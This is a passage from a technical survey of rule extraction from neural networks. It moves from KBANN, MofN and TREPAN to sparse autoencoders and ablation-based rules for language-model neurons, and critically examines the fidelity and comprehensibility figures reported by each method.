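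The choice of measure can change which rule a user receives. If a developer replaces the expanded length with the number of conditions, complexity becomes log N / log n, and the complexity of neuron 96's 3-of-4 rule rises from 0.14 to 0.43. With β set to 0.3, that rule still ranks first of the three under the original formula, but the single-pixel rule ranks first under the new one, even though it is wrong about three times as often as the 3-of-4 rule.

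## How neuron rules add up to a comprehensible network

The rules for neuron 96 show which pixels turn it on, but a user wants to know why the network classified a picture as a coat. Explaining that takes a chain of rules from the inputs to the answer, in which the consequent of one rule becomes an antecedent of the next. People can follow such a chain only if they know what the hidden neurons stand for. Towell and Shavlik solved this problem by naming the neurons before training. Other researchers avoid it by ignoring the neurons and describing only what the whole network does.

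### Chaining the rules

Suppose that a lender's network has hidden neurons called "reliable" and "able to pay", and that a program has extracted four rules from it. (The lender is invented, but the rules have the same structure as an example by Towell and Shavlik.)

- Approve applicants who are reliable and able to pay.
- Applicants are reliable if they have no past default.
- Applicants are also reliable if they have a guarantor and no other debts.
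- Applicants are able to pay if they have a job and savings.

An applicant with a job, savings and a past default can trace a refusal back through the chain of rules. The network didn't classify this applicant as reliable, and a guarantor would change that if the applicant has no other debts. If the neurons were called h1 and h2, the top rule would be "approve if h1 and h2", and to understand it the reader would have to look up both neurons and work out what their conditions have in common. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), a system that chains rules in this way, generates names such as h_2_n_0_leq_than_minus372440, which give the neuron's position and a threshold but not what the neuron detects.

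A program can also get rid of the hidden neurons by substituting their conditions into the top rule. Here this leaves two rules:

- Approve if the applicant has a job, savings and no past default.
- Approve if the applicant has a job, savings, a guarantor and no other debts.

The number of rules can grow quickly, however. If an answer requires five hidden neurons to be on, and each has four alternative rules, substituting those rules into the answer's rule produces 4⁵ = 1,024 rules. Leaving the rules in a chain requires only 21, four for each neuron and one for the answer, but they are useful only if the names of the five neurons mean something.

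### Names from existing rules

Towell and Shavlik's program, KBANN, turns rules that experts have already written into a network with named neurons before training begins:

1. It creates a neuron for each antecedent and consequent. Where a consequent has alternative rules, as "reliable" does, it adds a neuron for each alternative.
2. It puts large weights on the links that the rules require. For example, "able to pay" could get weights of 4 for a job and for savings, with a threshold of 6, so that it needs both.
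3. It adds links with small weights between other neurons, so that training can bring in conditions the experts left out.

At this stage the network gives the same answers as the rules. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights to fit the examples, and MofN extracts a new set of rules, which keep the old names.

This only works if "reliable" still means roughly the same after training. Towell and Shavlik report that meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they examined, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general. They explain that a meaning can shift when the experts' rules lack a concept the network needs, because training stretches an existing concept to cover it. For example, if homeowners repay more often and no neuron stands for wealth, owning a home may become part of "reliable". The extracted rule would include the new condition, but a reader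 who trusts the name might not check. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the program should at least flag such rules for review.

Bad starting rules can also stop a network from learning. Towell and Shavlik tested this on a standard artificial problem with 432 imaginary figures, in which the right answer is yes if exactly two of six statements about a figure are true. They started networks from 15 faulty versions of this rule. Seven of the 15 networks couldn't learn their training examples, although a network with random starting weights could learn the whole problem from 47% of the figures. Replacing a single right condition with a wrong one was enough to cause failure. When the networks learned the problem, MofN recovered the correct rule every time.

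### Finding genes with textbook rules

For their main tests, Towell and Shavlik used two problems from molecular biology, because few real problems had both classified examples and roughly correct rules. DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T.

In one problem, the network had to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Each of the 106 examples was 57 letters long, and half were promoters. The network had one input neuron for each of the four possible letters at each position, 228 in total. The rules from the biological literature were so strict that they classified none of the examples as promoters, which made them right half the time.

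The other problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between kept and discarded DNA. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik had introduced this task in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, with textbook rules that they called roughly correct. Each example had 60 letters, and the network had to classify the middle as one of two types of boundary or neither. The 21 textbook rules were right in 61% of cases, mainly because they usually gave "neither", which was correct for half the examples. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples chosen at random from the 3,190 available.

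They tested everything by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the one left out, until each part had served as the test set. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

On new promoter examples, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method tested, including SUBSET and programs that learn or revise rules without a network. On splice junctions, two of the programs that didn't use a network were about as accurate as MofN, and SUBSET was much less accurate. The table compares MofN's fidelity with SUBSET's on the training examples and includes the splice-junction figures given earlier.

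| Problem | Method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

(At least one figure in the top row is probably a misprint, because an average of 98% and 10% can't be 99%.)

The last column covers the network's mistakes. The promoter problem has only two answers, so when the network is wrong, rules that disagree with it are right. A fidelity of 10% means that the MofN rules gave the correct answer in nine out of ten of the cases that the network got wrong. This is good for prediction, but it means the rules can't explain the network's errors. According to Towell and Shavlik, the rules sometimes beat the network because many small weights together can pick up coincidences in the training data.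 MofN removes these weights, which shortens the rules and also eliminates much of what causes the network's errors.

### A rule about promoters

The rules that MofN extracted for promoters start with "a sequence is a promoter if it has Minus10 and Minus35". These are the biologists' names for two regions, about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene, where a protein attaches to the DNA. Each region has four alternative rules. One of the rules for Minus10 concerns three positions in a stretch of six letters:

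- At least two of these are true: the first letter is C, the second is A, the sixth is T.
- None of these is true: the first letter is A or G, the second is C, G or T, the sixth is C or G.

Together, these conditions are simpler than they look. The second letter has to be A, because every other letter is ruled out. The first must be C or T, the sixth must be A or T, and at least one of them must be the preferred letter. That leaves three patterns, where a dot stands for any letter:

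- T A . . . T
- C A . . . T
- C A . . . A

The first pattern is one of the original textbook rules for this region, so training appears to have kept that rule and added two variations. A biologist can compare the old and new versions directly because both are named Minus10.

The names also make it easy to see what the network stopped using. The original rules required a "conformation", a set of letter patterns outside the two regions meant to capture the twist of the DNA. The extracted rules don't include this condition, and another program that revised the rules without a network dropped it too. Towell and Shavlik take this as evidence that letters outside the two regions matter less than biologists had thought.

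Most of the rules are harder to read than this one. Five of the eight rules for the two regions still contain weights. One of them adds 3.0 for each match with one pattern and 1.8 for each match with another, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik call the result "somewhat murky", but far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links. They add that biologists could rewrite the rules as weight matrices, a format they already use.

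Towell and Shavlik judged comprehensibility by counting rules and antecedents and by reading the rules. SUBSET produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the textbooks, with about as many antecedents. But Towell and Shavlik counted MofN's rules before the final step, which can turn one weighted rule into as many as five simpler ones, so the figures somewhat overstate MofN's advantage. They didn't ask any biologists to use the rules on new sequences. Familiar names helped the students who read family rules in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment, and may well help biologists too, but nobody measured this for the DNA rules.

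### Neurons that the textbook doesn't cover

The textbook rules for splice junctions lacked some concepts the network needed. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, therefore added hidden neurons with no initial role. They connected each neuron to a stretch of only 20 letters and to a single output to keep it readable. The extra neurons made both the network and the extracted rules more accurate.

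Because no textbook names were available, the researchers labeled each neuron by the stretch it reads and the output it contributes to. For example, the neuron labeled E/I[-20..-1] reads the 20 letters before a possible boundary between a kept stretch and a discarded one. Its rule checks for C, A and G as the last three letters before the boundary. The label shows which letters the neuron reads, but a biologist still has to work out what the pattern means.

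The unnamed neurons caused two more problems. Because their weights started near zero, a neuron could learn to turn on when its pattern was absent just as easily as when it was present. This led to rules full of double negatives, which the researchers fixed by reversing the signs of those neurons. Some of the neurons also didn't switch cleanly between on and off until the researchers made their activation functions steeper.

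The rules were fairly stable between training runs. Of the 20 antecedents in a typical set of four rules, 14 also appeared in at least six of the nine other runs. But any two runs shared 89% of their training examples, so this doesn't show that networks trained on different data would learn the same features.

### Three ways to extract rules

In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle classified extraction methods by how far they look inside the network, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 81 methods, define the three classes as follows:

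- **Decompositional** methods extract rules for each hidden and output neuron, then combine them. SUBSET and MofN belong here.
- **Pedagogical** methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that connect its inputs with its outputs.
- **Eclectic** methods examine the inside of the network but produce rules that go straight from inputs to outputs. One example, DEDEC, uses the weights to find the most important inputs and then looks for rules about those.

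The boundaries are not sharp. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class a method called validity interval analysis as eclectic, while *NN2Rules* lists it as pedagogical. Researchers still use the basic division, for example in *Bern2Edge* (2026), and still develop methods that go neuron by neuron. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) works upward from the first layer and tries to write each neuron as an exact logical formula. If it can't, it uses the closest formula it finds, as measured by

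λ = exp(−average difference between the outputs)

A formula that always matches the neuron scores 1, and one that is off by 0.1 on average scores about 0.90.

### TREPAN's questions to the network

A pedagogical method needs no names for hidden neurons because its rules don't mention them. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced an influential one, TREPAN, in 1995. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, they describe how it builds a decision tree whose tests are M-of-N rules. It chooses each test using the network's outputs for at least 1,000 cases. When too few real examples reach that point in the tree, it generates new ones and runs the network on them.

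Made-up cases can reveal behavior that the training data doesn't show. TREPAN draws each input's value separately, so even if no past borrower had both a job and a default, it can create an applicant with both and find that the network classifies them as a rejection. For the same reason, it may create cases that never occur in practice and use part of the tree to classify them.

The tree grows first where it can gain the most fidelity. For each endpoint, TREPAN calculates

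priority = share of cases that reach it × (1 − fidelity there)

An endpoint that 40% of cases reach, with 95% fidelity, gets a priority of 0.02. One that only 10% reach, with 70% fidelity, gets 0.03, so TREPAN splits it first. In the experiments, it stopped splitting after at most 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two DNA problems, which were recognizing promoters and recognizing DNA that codes for proteins. Its trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of new examples. They were also more accurate than trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. For DNA that codes for proteins, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

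The lowest fidelity, 85.7%, was for promoters. This is hardly comparable with MofN's 99%, because Craven and Shavlik used a larger and more complex set of promoters, used ordinary networks rather than ones built from textbook rules, and measured fidelity on new examples instead of training examples. Like Towell and Shavlik, they did not test comprehensibility with readers. They call it "problematic to measure" and use the size of the tree instead.

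### NeuroRule's evolving rules

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) also works from outside the network but searches for rules by a process modeled on evolution. (An older, decompositional method has the same name.) The program starts with 100 sets of rules, scores each by how often its output matches the network's, and produces a new generation by combining and randomly altering the better ones. It does this 200 times. In some runs, the program also favors sets with fewer conditions.

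The researchers tested the method on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For breast cancer, favoring short sets cut their average size from between 39 and 73 conditions, depending on how much of the data the network had trained on, to between 1.5 and 2.5. For diabetes, the average fell from between 101 and 197 to between about 6 and 14. The short sets were often at least as accurate as the long ones.

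But counting conditions can make the rules look simpler than they are. A condition may multiply a measurement, raise it to a power or compare it with another measurement. Several rules may also apply at once, and a weighted vote then decides the result. As in the earlier studies, nobody tested the rules on readers.

NeuroRule's published tables also give the rules' accuracy rather than their fidelity, although the program aims for fidelity. For breast cancer, we can work out some of the missing figures. In one test, the researchers trained the network on patients in the middle 80% of the data, then tested it separately on new patients from that group and on patients with more extreme measurements. The network was right about every new patient from the middle group, so the rules' accuracy there, 94.7%, is also their fidelity. For the extreme patients, the network was right in 75.9% of cases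 and the short rules in 92.5%. They must have disagreed about at least 16.6% of these patients, so the rules' fidelity was 83.4% or lower. Kodavanti and colleagues reasonably present the higher accuracy as a success, since a doctor may prefer the rules to the network. But if a hospital kept using the network, the rules would give a misleading account of how the network classifies unusual patients.

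NeuroRule can also work without the training data, by running the network on random inputs within the normal range of each measurement. The resulting rules were usually less accurate on real patients. The researchers attribute this to the network's poor behavior where it had few training examples, which the rules reproduce. That may be an advantage for someone investigating the network.

### How exact rules multiply

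Exact rules, such as those from *NN2Rules*, avoid all these gaps in fidelity. The method works through a network neuron by neuron, without treating neurons as switches. Its worked example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The two hidden neurons are

n₁ = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

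and the answer is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. Both neurons output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other. Substituting this into the final step gives two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big. The hidden neurons have disappeared, so nobody has to name them.

In larger networks, a neuron may follow a different formula for each of many groups of inputs. The program then has to combine each neuron's groups with those of the others, and six neurons with ten groups each could have a million combinations. *NN2Rules* reduces the number of combinations by putting the inputs in every rule in a fixed order, but this also splits up simple rules. If savings came first in the order for the loan model, "job and no past default" would become two rules, one for applicants with savings and one for applicants without.

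Tests of the method used networks with only nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next. The table gives the number of exact rules for a "yes" answer and the number left after dropping those that apply to none of the training examples. It also shows the fidelity of the remaining rules and of a simplified TREPAN on new cases.

| Data | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity, all cases (kept rules / TREPAN) | Fidelity, network's errors (kept rules / TREPAN) |
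|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% / 94.9% | 98.2% / 85.5% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% / 93.6% | 93.3% / 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% / 98.4% | 53.1% / 87.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% / 95.1% | 53.8% / 38.5% |

Nobody can take in 12,802 rules, even though they describe a tiny network perfectly. Dropping rules helps with income but can do harm elsewhere. For nursery admissions, removing 38 of the 280 rules lowers overall fidelity by only 1.5 percentage points, but fidelity on the network's errors falls from 100% to 53.1%. Evidently, many of the errors involved kinds of applicant that were missing from the training data, and the dropped rules covered them. The comparison is also a little unfair to TREPAN, because the simplified version of it used only the training examples and couldn't generate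 new cases.

### What each route can show

Decompositional rules can show where in a network a decision went wrong. In the lender's chain, a developer can see whether "reliable" or "able to pay" caused a refusal, and therefore which weights to correct. A tree from TREPAN might predict the same refusal without using either concept. It also couldn't distinguish the original loan neuron from the simpler one that ignores savings. With complete rules, a regulator can see how the network would treat people unlike anyone in the training data. In the income example, 12,249 of the 12,802 rules cover such people.

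Pedagogical methods can describe models that decompositional methods can't. A regulator who is allowed to submit test applications to a lender but not to see its model's weights can still build a tree, even if the model isn't a neural network. The regulator can also choose the mix of cases. A tree based on typical applicants briefly describes what happens to most people, while one based only on applicants with a past default could use all 15 of its tests on that group. Neuron rules don't show how many applicants of each kind will apply, because the weights don't contain that information.

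## Neuron rules in deep networks and language models

Towell and Shavlik could read their networks because most hidden neurons started out with a name from a textbook. Hidden neurons in image classifiers and language models start without names, and training seldom gives a neuron a single function. Researchers have found short, accurate rules for some layers of these networks. In other cases, they have had to accept rules that are often wrong or replace the neurons with something easier to name.

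### Why deep networks resist rules

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a major obstacle called superposition, in which a network can fit more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each concept by switching on two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts, and each neuron takes part in three. Even a perfectly accurate rule for the first neuron could be "on if the text mentions dogs, bridges or Tuesdays". To recognize dogs, a reader would have to look at two neurons together.

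This arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If one concept switches on neurons 1 and 2 and another switches on neurons 3 and 4 at the same time, all four are on, and the layer looks the same as it would if all six concepts were present.

A second difficulty is that errors build up when rules are chained through several layers. Suppose a rule for the answer depends on five hidden neurons, each of which depends on five neurons in the layer below. That makes 30 rules for hidden neurons. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all 30 are right in only about 21% of cases (0.95³⁰). Some of the errors wouldn't change the answer, but a reader following the chain would often come across a false step.

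### Testing one layer at a time

Odense and d'Avila Garcez measured how well M-of-N rules describe each layer of a deep network. They applied their search, which weighs a rule's error against its complexity, to three networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each network had two layers of image-pattern detectors (16 in the first and 8 in the second), a layer of 128 neurons and a final layer with one neuron per digit.

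Two of the networks differed only in the activation function of their first two layers. One used the rectified linear function and the other used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. In the third network, the first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images without using the digit labels. Only the final layer was trained to classify the digits.

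The researchers tested the rules on 5,000 images. They gave each rule the network's real values from the layer below, so that errors couldn't build up. Their figures therefore apply to single layers, and a chain of the same rules would probably do worse.

In the first two networks, no hidden layer had rules that they considered both short and accurate enough. The third layer was the hardest to describe. They suspect that many of its inputs each matter too little to include in a rule but together have a significant effect. Rules for the tanh network could be much simpler without losing much accuracy, perhaps because tanh levels off, which makes neurons behave more like switches. Short rules for its second layer were still wrong in 8.4% of cases.

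The final layer was much easier. The same was true in two more networks, one for faces and one for clothing. The table shows the rules' average complexity, on the 0 to 1 scale used for neuron 96, and how often they agreed with the output neurons.

| Data | Complexity, no penalty | Fidelity | Complexity, light penalty | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Olivetti) | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
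| Digits (MNIST) | 0.70 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

For the digits, a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to a rule such as "4 of 8" out of 128 possible inputs. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, so if an output neuron is on only for its own digit, the rule "never on" already agrees with it about 90% of the time. This makes the fidelity of 98.7% a little less impressive, though the short rules still remove most of the remaining error.

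The eight inputs are also unnamed neurons from the third layer, the layer that rules describe worst. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest explaining these neurons with other methods, such as measures of which inputs matter most.

The autoencoder reversed the pattern. Its third layer was easier to describe than those of the other two networks, but the search found no accurate rule of any complexity for its final layer. (The paper's abstract contradicts its results section by including autoencoders among the networks with readable final layers.) The researchers do not identify the cause. One possibility is that ordinary training arranges the third layer around the ten digits, so a few neurons can identify each one. Training an autoencoder does not encourage this arrangement, since it only requires the network to preserve the image.

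Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but that it can explain parts of a network. Their results can't establish whether it is impossible in general, because the search tries only M-of-N rules and adds inputs in order of weight. A more thorough search might find simpler and more accurate rules. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the limits come from the method or the networks. A layer's position also doesn't determine how well rules describe it. In a small network that rates cars, simple rules matched the first hidden layer about 90% of the time and the second about 98%.

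Rules can disagree with a network on unusual inputs. In a further test, the researchers altered 1,000 images of digits so that the network misclassified every one. When they replaced its final layer with their most complex M-of-N rules, the modified network classified 376 of the images correctly. The rules may therefore be useful as a defense, but they misdescribe the original network's behavior on at least those 376 images.

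### Rules about what an image network detects

One way to avoid a long chain of rules is to start from a late layer and leave everything before it unexplained. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) does this for image networks, starting from the last layer of kernels, which are pattern detectors that apply the same weights all over an image. It measures how strongly each kernel responds to an image and records whether the response exceeds that kernel's threshold, so each image becomes a row of yes/no values. A rule-learning program then looks for rules that predict the class from these rows.

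The rules can have exceptions, as in "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". A rule for photographs of rooms might be "the image shows a bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless exception 1 applies", and another rule would define exception 1.

The table shows how the rules did on new images, averaged over five runs. Size is the total number of conditions. The last two columns are for networks trained further with a method that makes only a few kernels respond strongly to each class.

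| Classes | Network's accuracy | Fidelity | Size | Fidelity, few kernels | Size, few kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the information lost when each kernel's response is reduced to a yes or no, since more classes need more kernels. The number of classes can't be the whole reason, because the rules for 43 traffic signs did better than the rules for ten kinds of room. The signs have clearer edges, and the network itself was much better at recognizing them. An earlier system, *ERIC* (2020), also turned kernels into logical rules and at best lost an average of 10% in accuracy. Padalkar's group reports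 that ERIC's rules for the ten kinds of room had a fidelity of only 39% and contained 208 conditions.

Whether the rules describe the real computation depends on which system the user has. Padalkar and colleagues replace all the layers after the kernels with the rules, so in the new system the rules do compute the answer from the kernels' responses. But they only approximate the original network, and for ten kinds of room they disagree with it more often than not. The rule-learning program receives the kernels' responses but not the weights in the layers it replaces, so it can't show how those layers worked.

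The names come from photographs in which people have marked every object. For each kernel, the program takes the ten images with the strongest response, keeps only the regions where the kernel responds, and calculates which objects fill them. If cabinets score 0.5, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, a margin of 0.1 produces the name "cabinets1 door1", because the door's score is within 0.1 of the highest.

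To check the names, the researchers judged whether at least one named object was visible where the kernel responded in test images that the system had classified correctly. A wider margin raised the success rate, but it also gave kernels more names and therefore more chances to pass. The check also can't show that the kernel responds because of the object. A "bathtub" kernel might respond to white tiles, which are usually in the same place as bathtubs. A better test would be to cover the bathtub and check whether the kernel stops responding.

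### Rules about emotions in tweets

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, apply a similar approach to transformers and use a test of this kind for the names. For each class, their program looks for neurons that respond more strongly to that class than to the others. It chooses each neuron's threshold to maximize

purity = share of the class at or above the threshold + share of the other inputs below it

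A neuron that is on for 90% of sad tweets and off for 85% of other tweets has a purity of 1.75. A perfect neuron scores 2, and one that responds to both groups alike scores 1. The program keeps the best neurons, records which of their on-off combinations occur within the class, and uses a decision tree to reduce these combinations to a shorter set of rules.

On four small tests, the rules agreed with the networks in 90% to 93% of cases. Competing methods agreed slightly more often on three of them, but Geng's rules were much shorter. The high scores on the fourth test, which concerned two types of breast cancer, mean little because only 8.7% of the patients had the rarer type. A rule that always predicted the more common type would be right 91.3% of the time, slightly more often than Geng's rules (90.7%).

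Geng and colleagues then tested DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer with about 66 million weights that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. They extracted a separate set of rules from each layer. The rules' accuracy rose from 39% in the first layer to 80.58% in the last, compared with 80.59% for the network itself.

However, the main results for DistilBERT don't include the rules' fidelity. If the rules and the network were wrong about different tweets, they would agree on only about 61% of all tweets. The last layer's rules are also still too many to keep in mind, with 114 combinations that each have four to six conditions on average.

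To name the conditions, the program masks a word in a tweet, and if a rule that was true becomes false, the rule depends on that word in that tweet. In the first layer, the most important rule for sadness depended mainly on words such as "the" and "of" near the end of a tweet. "Sad" and "depression" began to appear in the middle layers, and in the last layer the list consisted almost entirely of words such as "sad", "lost" and "nightmare".

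Masking gives better evidence than looking at examples because it shows the effect of changing the input. But the program can find only what is on the researchers' list of candidates, which pairs single words with simple positions such as "at the start" or "after the verb" and has no entry for sarcasm. When used to detect sad tweets, the words it found had an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are sad with the share of sad tweets that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.) The network probably uses a good deal of information that these words don't capture.

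### Replacing neurons with sparse features

Instead of choosing among existing neurons, researchers can look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the values x in a layer as a sum of learned patterns, called features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern across all the neurons, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current token. The second network is trained to reproduce x closely while keeping most of the strengths at zero. In the layer with four neurons and six concepts, it would ideally find six features, one for each pair of neurons, so "dogs" would have its own feature.

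Features still need names, and language models usually write them after reading passages in which the feature is active. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines one occurrence of the word "growing", for which four features were active. The two strongest captured that it was the "-ing" form of "grow". This example is deliberately simple. In many other cases, more features are active and some are hard to interpret.

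A good way to check a feature's name is to test whether someone who has seen only the name can tell when the feature will be active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does this for sets of tokens. A language model gets 30 tokens from a set and 30 similar tokens from outside it, and writes a rule of up to 20 words, such as "starts with b". In a separate query, it gets only the rule and a new list of tokens, and picks the ones that match. The F1 score of its choices in effect measures the fidelity of the name.

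The same study shows that the features may not match the concepts people expect. It looked for units in sparse autoencoders that represent the first letter of a token. Some autoencoders with very few active units had no unit for a given letter. The closest units responded to only 9% to 70% of the tokens that began with it, and no other unit covered the rest.

Even an accurate description of a feature may not explain what the feature contributes to a rule. *GateWatch* (2026) connects yes/no features with logical gates such as "and" and "or" to build small classifiers for monitoring language models. One classifier uses three features to classify sentences as acceptable English or not. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features, describes one as referring to growth, financial performance and scientific findings, and another as referring to legal terms and evidence. It has no description for the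 third. The classifier scores 80%, but a reader couldn't guess its purpose from these descriptions.

*GateWatch* also illustrates the difference between using a model's features and explaining the model. Its gates are exactly what the small classifier computes, but they don't show how the language model itself would decide whether a sentence is acceptable.

Features may not always be better than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that for the tasks they studied, explanations based on the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers needed no more units than explanations based on sparse features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented single steps,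 such as finding the state, and changing them changed the model's answer. This is direct evidence that the neurons take part in the computation, but a set of a hundred neurons is still not a rule that a person can read.

### Rules for attention features

Names based on examples show what switches a feature on but rarely what keeps it off, and this is hard to fix by reading more examples. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) therefore derive rules from the model's weights.

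They study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each token so far a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. It then calculates

push on a feature = Σ (share of attention × value)

where a token's value is positive if it promotes the feature and negative if it suppresses it. The feature is active if the total is high enough. This leads to three types of rule:

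- **Skip-gram rules** switch a feature on when one token follows another, with any text in between. One feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- **Absence rules** keep a feature off when a distracting token is present. One feature is active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

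The web-address feature shows why the second type is easy to miss. The value of "://" is 0.119, while that of "twitter" is −0.007, which is barely negative. But "com" attends more to "twitter" than to "://". Suppose that "://" normally gets 60% of the attention, which contributes 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071. If "twitter" gets 50% and "://" only 30%, the total falls to 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.5 × 0.007 = 0.032. (These shares are invented, but the values are real.) "Twitter" therefore suppresses the feature mostly by drawing attention away from "://". Someone who read only the passages that activate the feature would label it "the end of a web address" and miss this exception.

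Friedman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each attention head and tested 100 features per head. Each rule could use any of about 600 million pairs of earlier and current input features. The program narrows these to 10,000 by looking for the largest values and the strongest attention, then ranks them.

The researchers report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. Later layers needed more rules and had lower scores. The program also found a possible distractor for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and for more features in later layers. To confirm that distractors have an effect, the researchers inserted the distracting token up to four times before passages that activated a feature in the first layer. The feature's activation weakened as they added more copies.

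The scoring method makes it easy for rules to score well. For each feature, half the test passages were those with the strongest activation, and the other half were random passages where the feature was off. Random text seldom contains a web address with "twitter" in it, so a skip-gram rule that ignores the exception could still get a perfect score. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such tests rarely include passages that resemble the positive examples but do not activate the feature.

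These rules are closer to the network's own computation than rules learned from examples, because every pair corresponds to a real term in the calculation. They are still an approximation, since the program keeps only some of the pairs and ignores whatever the sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce. It also treats each pair independently, although one pair can promote a feature while another suppresses it, for instance because the two words are too far apart.

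The conditions in the first layer refer to actual tokens, so they need no invented names. In later layers, they refer to features that themselves need describing. The researchers could replace those features with the rules of earlier layers, but the list would grow, and it would be incomplete unless it also covered the feed-forward layers in between.

### Rules that predict when a neuron matters

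Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, ask the narrower question of which inputs make the model depend on a particular neuron. They build on work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models seem to do arithmetic with many small rules of thumb. Individual neurons respond to patterns such as a number ending in 0 or a result within a certain range, and each makes some answers more likely.

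The researchers gave three models addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems on numbers below 300. While a model was writing its answer, they replaced the value of a neuron (here, a single number in the output of a feed-forward layer) with its average, and recorded which answers changed. A program then looked for a rule that predicts the changes, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A language model suggested many of the conditions, but a computer had to be able to test each one on the problem. The rule can therefore be checked by whether it predicts correctly, and nobody has to judge whether a name fits the neuron.

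A model has tens of thousands of these neurons, so the program replaces whole groups at once. If few answers change, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half. It can find a single important neuron among 1,024 in about 20 tests.

To see what this shortcut misses, the researchers also tested neurons one by one in part of the experiment. On arithmetic, they found 596 neurons whose replacement spoiled at least a fifth of the correct answers in some group of problems. The shortcut found 456 of them, including all 89 whose replacement spoiled at least half. But it found only 24 of the 207 neurons whose replacement turned wrong answers into right ones. The effect of such a neuron can disappear when the program replaces its neighbors too.

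The next table shows how many of the neurons it found had a rule that predicted the changes well on new problems. Predicting well meant a correlation of at least 0.70 between predicted and actual changes, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Correct answers before | Important neurons found | With a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
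| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

The figure of 114 may overstate how well the method works. When the researchers chose and scored the rules on all the problems instead, only 41 of the larger Qwen2 model's 135 neurons met the standard. In a control across all their main experiments, they started the search from deliberately scrambled rules and still found good rules for 124 neurons, compared with 399 for the real method. Finding such a rule is therefore not strong evidence by itself.

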